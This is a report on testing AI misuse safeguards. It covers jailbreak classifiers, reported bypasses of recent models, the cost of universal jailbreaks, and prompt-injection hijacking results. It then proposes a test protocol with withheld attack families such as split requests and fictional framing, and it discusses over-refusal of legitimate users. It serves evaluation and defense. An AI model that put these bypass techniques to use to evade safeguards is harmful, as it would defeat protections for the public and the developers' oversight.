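Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had the company's strongest safeguards yet against misuse in cyberattacks. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated at launch that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that the weapons classifiers refused, since a session can contain many requests, but the cyber safeguards clearly affected legitimate users more.

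Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The company restored access on 1 July.

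Anthropic took less than three weeks to build the new classifier and restore the model, but the 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic also argues that the bypass was minor, because much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

That argument led to a severity scale, which Anthropic published in draft. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. The voice contests similarly gave less weight to spoofs that the verification software would reject anyway. The weakness of such a scale is that a company may be using it to rate its own failures.

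One researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 had already shown how hard it is to agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Blocked requests go to another model, so users may not always notice which one answered.

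Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the scale, so less serious jailbreaks may exist. Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the model is better at cyberattacks, but the company reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, partly because it now allows users to search source code for flaws.

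OpenAI's figures show a large improvement in the model itself. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier test periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks, and people inside and outside the company also tested the model. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as high risk. OpenAI says that Astra gives fewer unnecessary refusals too, so the gain did not come simply from refusing more of everything.

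### Whether safeguards fail or make attacks costly

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense is not robust if any adaptive attack beats it. Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make a model impervious to jailbreaks, but claims that its classifiers make successful ones take a great deal of effort. These positions are compatible, and much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring success rates differently. The rates above 90% are for attacks that had many chances to improve. The 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is calculated over every attempt, including the failures that came before a success.

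The defenses also differed. Most of the 12 came from research papers, and the separate detectors were mainly small networks trained on known attacks, whereas Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject and have been through several rounds of attack and repair.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against the models. For Grok 4.5, covering every field tested cost $58, and covering cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

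GPT-5.6 Sol held out even though the model refused only 59% of cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests. Its classifiers probably stopped much of what the model did not refuse, which supports using several layers of safeguards.

The $14,000 is the price of breaking these models with the methods in FAR.AI's test, which mostly recombined known techniques. The researchers held some attacks back. They also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. AISI's experts, who develop new techniques, found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by their 2025 report.

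People disagree about whether breaking safeguards takes enough time and money to deter attackers. Seven hours of expert work or $14,000 would deter a curious amateur, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Once somebody has found a jailbreak, others can use it until the developer notices. AISI argues that safeguards are useful because they delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives everyone else time to prepare. That delay shrinks if an attacker can switch to an equally capable model that costs $58 to break.

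The case for making attacks harder is stronger for weapons than for prompt injection. Somebody seeking help with a weapon needs a technique that keeps working over many questions, and repeated failures may get their account banned. An attacker who plants instructions in emails can send thousands and needs only one to work. Even against the best model in the 2026 contest, which had an attack success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who reached 200 assistants could expect one success. Real attackers would usually know less about their targets than the contestants did, though.

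## Designing a test of AI safeguards from the contest record

A spoof detector and an AI safeguard classifier have enough in common for the contests to be a useful guide. Both are usually neural networks trained on labelled examples to output a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so no developer can collect examples of them all. Both systems also have far more genuine users than attackers.

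### Where the comparison breaks down

A spoof detector looks for traces that the forger's tools leave. The words hardly matter, since a cloned voice reading a shopping list is still a spoof. An AI safeguard has to judge what a request means and what somebody might do with the answer. An engineer fixing a software flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask the same question in the same words, so the text alone doesn't always show whether the model should answer. The voice contest organisers knew which recordings were fake because they had commissioned them. To label its test requests, a company has to write a policy and ask people to apply it, and those people will disagree about some requests.

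The contests' method of sorting attacks by shared components doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, which have no waveform generator. The warning about accidental clues still applies, because a classifier that should respond to meaning can instead learn that the harmful examples in its training data were longer or more tidily written than the harmless ones.

The safeguard also has an advantage over a spoof detector. A forger could in principle remove every trace of forgery, but someone who wants help with a weapon needs a useful answer, so a classifier that reads the answer can look for the content that makes it useful. Attackers can partly get around this by disguising the answer or asking for it in pieces.

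Attackers can also keep querying a live AI service, and few contest detectors had to withstand this. The contests' main measure, the error rate on withheld attacks, is therefore optimistic for a safeguard, because it leaves out what attackers learn from the replies. Committing to a threshold in advance matters as much for an AI service as it does for a bank.

AI companies also have defenses that the contest rules excluded. Each score in the voice contests had to depend on a single recording, but a company can look at an account's whole history, ban the user, add another classifier or retrain the existing one. Testing the classifier alone can therefore understate how well the whole system is protected. The voice contest organisers dealt with a similar problem in 2019 by scoring the detector together with the verification software. Bans do little against prompt injection, however, because the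 malicious text reaches the model through an innocent user's account.

### Whether a fixed test is worth running

Nasr and colleagues object to claims of robustness that rest on a fixed list of attacks. They point to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. They think researchers now test language model defenses less rigorously than image researchers tested theirs ten years ago.

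*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much testing against a fixed list of attacks can overstate a model's security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, studied an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks in a public test called AgentDojo, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat settings.

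A fixed test cannot show that a safeguard is secure. But the old result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not wrong, since the model had become better at resisting known attacks, and many people who misuse AI will only copy those. A fixed test also shows whether an update has made anything worse, because the company can run exactly the same requests before and after. Human attackers are poorly suited to that comparison because they differ in skill and improve with practice.

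Fixed tests are also better at finding accidental clues. An attacker who gets through learns that a trick works, but not necessarily why. The voice researchers who trimmed silence from recordings changed one property at a time, so they could see its effect. Fixed tests also work for measuring how often a classifier wrongly refuses harmless requests, which is one of the two kinds of error that matter. Harmless users don't adapt to the classifier, so a fixed collection of their requests is a fair test as long as the company keeps it up to date.

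### Choosing what to withhold

Suppose a company wants to test a classifier that stops its general assistant from helping with cyberattacks. The company sorts known attacks into, say, 12 families and leaves four whole families out of the training data. Holding back a few examples from every family would be easier, but it would test the classifier only on kinds of attack it had seen in training.

One of the four should be old. The splicing synthesiser MaryTTS became hard to detect again in the 2024 closed condition, whose training data no longer included it. Developers who keep adding the latest jailbreaks to their training data could likewise let old ones drop out of it.

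No company wants to ship a classifier that was deliberately not trained on known attacks, so it can train a second copy without the four attack families for this test and ship the one trained on everything. The result then shows how well the company's training method handles new attacks, which is what the company needs to know, although the shipped classifier may behave a little differently.

Withholding attack families is also incomplete, because a classifier built on a pre-trained language model has probably been exposed to discussions of published jailbreaks, just as a pre-trained speech model may have been trained on recordings of the test speakers. Outside testers should therefore invent at least one attack family for the test.

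The company should also withhold entire sources of harmless traffic from training, because unfamiliar genuine speech hurt detection more than new attacks did in the 2021 deepfake task. In the example, it trains on general chat and withholds requests from an IT helpdesk, from Portuguese speakers and from students on a computer security course.

Finally, the test needs hidden subsets in which suspected shortcuts don't work. Suppose a language model wrote most of the harmful training examples, which are long and tidy. The harmless ones come from real users and are short and full of typing errors. The team rewrites 1,000 attacks from known families in the users' style and checks that the request itself hasn't changed. If 1% of the originals get past the classifier and 18% of the rewritten ones do, the classifier was relying partly on style. The team should also rewrite harmless requests in the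 tidy style to see whether the classifier refuses more of them.

### Fixing the threshold and reporting the worst result

Before anyone runs the test, the company sets the threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of general chat in its development data. These are the results of the test copy at that threshold:

| Test data (invented numbers) | In training data | Requests | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
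| **Attacks** | | | **Got through** |
| Eight known families | Yes | 4,000 | 40 (1%) |
| Fictional framing, an old trick | No | 500 | 15 (3%) |
| Less common languages | No | 500 | 10 (2%) |
| Text inside images | No | 500 | 5 (1%) |
| Requests split over several messages | No | 500 | 210 (42%) |
| **Harmless requests** | | | **Refused** |
| General chat | Yes | 20,000 | 20 (0.1%) |
| IT helpdesk | No | 5,000 | 15 (0.3%) |
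| Portuguese speakers | No | 5,000 | 10 (0.2%) |
| Security students | No | 5,000 | 300 (6%) |

Overall, 4.7% of the attacks got through. That average depends on the mix of attacks, and two-thirds of the attempts came from known families. Split requests succeeded 42% of the time, and an attacker could use only those. The company should therefore report the success rate of the attack family that succeeded most often, alongside the average.

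The same applies to refusals. If security students make up 1% of users and everyone else resembles general chat, the overall refusal rate is about 0.16%, which looks close to the target. But the classifier refuses the students 60 times as often as other users, and the students probably have some of the best reasons to ask.

For each group of users, the company should also publish the results at the threshold that would have worked best for that group, as Wang and colleagues did for whole detectors in the 2024 voice contest. This would show whether a different threshold could fix the students' refusals or whether the company needs better training data.

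### When no attack gets through

A company may find that none of its attempts succeeded, and will want to know how reassuring that is. If every try has the same chance of success p, and the tries are independent, the probability that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

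p ≈ 3 / n

Zero successes in 500 tries therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate, and zero in 3,000 lowers the bound to 0.1%. The approximation overestimates the bound when n is small, so the exact equation is better there.

The rule's conditions rarely hold for attacks. As with the contests' recordings, results on 500 versions of one trick are weak evidence about other tricks. Even if the four withheld families were a random sample of attackers' methods and the classifier had stopped all four, as many as 53% of methods could still work.

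Repeated attempts at the same attack are also not independent. CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, and the average rose to 80% when CAISI attempted each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have failed every time.

The larger problem is that p changes when the attacker learns. After a person fails 1,000 times, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.3%, but that person may then understand the failures and find a technique that works on most requests. Whoever found the single high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers would hardly have needed another 198,000 attempts to use it again. For this kind of attacker, the time or money spent before the first success is more informative than the success rate per attempt.

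### Attackers who know the defense

In the last stage, the company asks skilled people to beat the version it intends to ship. These attackers should know how the defense works, since a company cannot count on keeping the design secret.

The company also has to state the attackers' budget, because "nobody broke it" could mean that they tried for an afternoon or for six months. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* notes a similar effect in tests of AI agents, whose measured abilities change when the limit on computing is raised. For automated attacks, the budget should include the number of queries. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a widely used attack program, makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, to find one short string. A researcher can run that many against a private copy, but a customer who tried would probably have their account closed.

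The feedback an attacker gets also matters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's inner workings, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. The contests never isolated how much feedback helps an attacker, but a company can measure this by randomly assigning its testers to different levels of feedback.

In the example, the company gives 12 testers 40 hours each to find one technique that gets useful answers to at least 15 of 20 forbidden requests. Six testers see only the assistant's replies, and two succeed, after 14 and 31 hours. The other six also see the classifier's scores, and five succeed, the fastest in four hours. This suggests that hiding the scores makes attacks harder, but with so few testers, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

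In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed record that plots, for each tester, the number of forbidden requests fulfilled against the time spent. They would score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with the unguarded model's, so a technique that produces vague answers would score low.

They also explain how to include account bans without wasting the testers' time. The company tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue. For each of these bans, it adds the time a separate team needed to get a new account to the tester's total. If a new account takes five hours and the slower successful tester in the first group would have been banned four times, that tester's total rises from 31 hours to 51.

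### Repeating the test

After the attackers finish, the company adds their techniques to the training data and runs the whole fixed test again on a new test copy. Suppose the share of split requests that get through falls from 42% to 30%, but the share for fictional framing rises from 3% to 9% and refusals of security students rise from 6% to 8%. The repair has helped against split requests but made the other two results worse, which the company would have missed if it had tested only the techniques it had just trained against.

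A withheld family also becomes less useful as a test with repeated use. Even if the company never trains on it, the developers see the results each time and will tend to keep changes that improve them, much as contest teams could tune their detectors to a leaderboard. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the testers' queries out of training, except through routine patching that would also happen after launch. The company can also replace one or two families each time and move the old ones to the regression set.

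Outside attackers can supply replacements. CAISI helped analyse the Gray Swan prompt-injection contest and plans to use the contestants' attacks to improve its own tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Bounties also bring in attacks after launch. But UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity authority, warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of effort, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

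NIST (2026) has also published a mathematical argument for repeated testing. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and NIST presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof doesn't establish how often a company should test, which depends on how fast attackers work and how often the system changes.

### Official guidance

The protocol matches official guidance most closely at the attacker stage. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, recommends setting the testers' goal and the measure of success beforehand. It says testers should have at least as much information as a real attacker and no incentives that conflict with breaking the system. If they have less time or skill than real attackers, the developer can give them extra access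 or an easier task. The draft also advises a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after launch, and suggests another round of attacks when a developer adds safeguards.

Its list of what to document after such an exercise covers the goal, team, resources and results, but not how often the safeguard refuses harmless requests. A developer could satisfy it with a classifier that blocked half of all legitimate questions about computer security. The contests always counted rejected genuine users as well as accepted attacks, and a safeguard test should also count both kinds of error.

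In February 2025, UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps: state the requirements, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. The evidence can include fixed data sets as well as attacks by people or programs, and UK AISI wants third parties to gather or check some of it. The fixed test described here is compatible with these principles, and the contest record shows what to withhold.

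Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, tackle the last step, deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. Their model concerns a novice who needs answers to r requests and can make Q requests a day, which takes r/Q days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, the novice needs that much longer to reach the same chance of causing harm:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

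In an invented example, a novice who makes 10 requests a day needs 20 days to make 200 requests. If the safeguards add 30 days, the novice needs 50. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that they deter people who would work on the attempt for 20 days but not for 50. Experts have to estimate how many such people there are, and Clymer and colleagues admit that the model's inputs are highly uncertain.

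The model also estimates how quickly the developer must react. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a promise to fix problems within one month was enough. This reasoning works for harmful projects that take weeks. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few requests can do serious damage.

Newer official documents mostly cover other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) covers standard question sets that a computer can run and mark. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of AI institutes, explicitly leaves out safeguard testing, even the parts that evaluators can automate. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft NIST released in November, covers measuring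 uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people can already do.

NIST has adopted the contest practice of testing models on data their developers cannot see, though not for safeguards. Its programme, described in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026), starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science. A similar service for safeguards would let companies compare results on the same withheld attacks, but somebody would have to keep those attacks secret and up to date.

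It is unclear who would do this in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in early November that the government's AI testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although the draft on uplift came out later that month. UK AISI plans to work with companies on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to impose requirements. Developers can therefore still decide which attacks to withhold, how long testers get and which results to publish.
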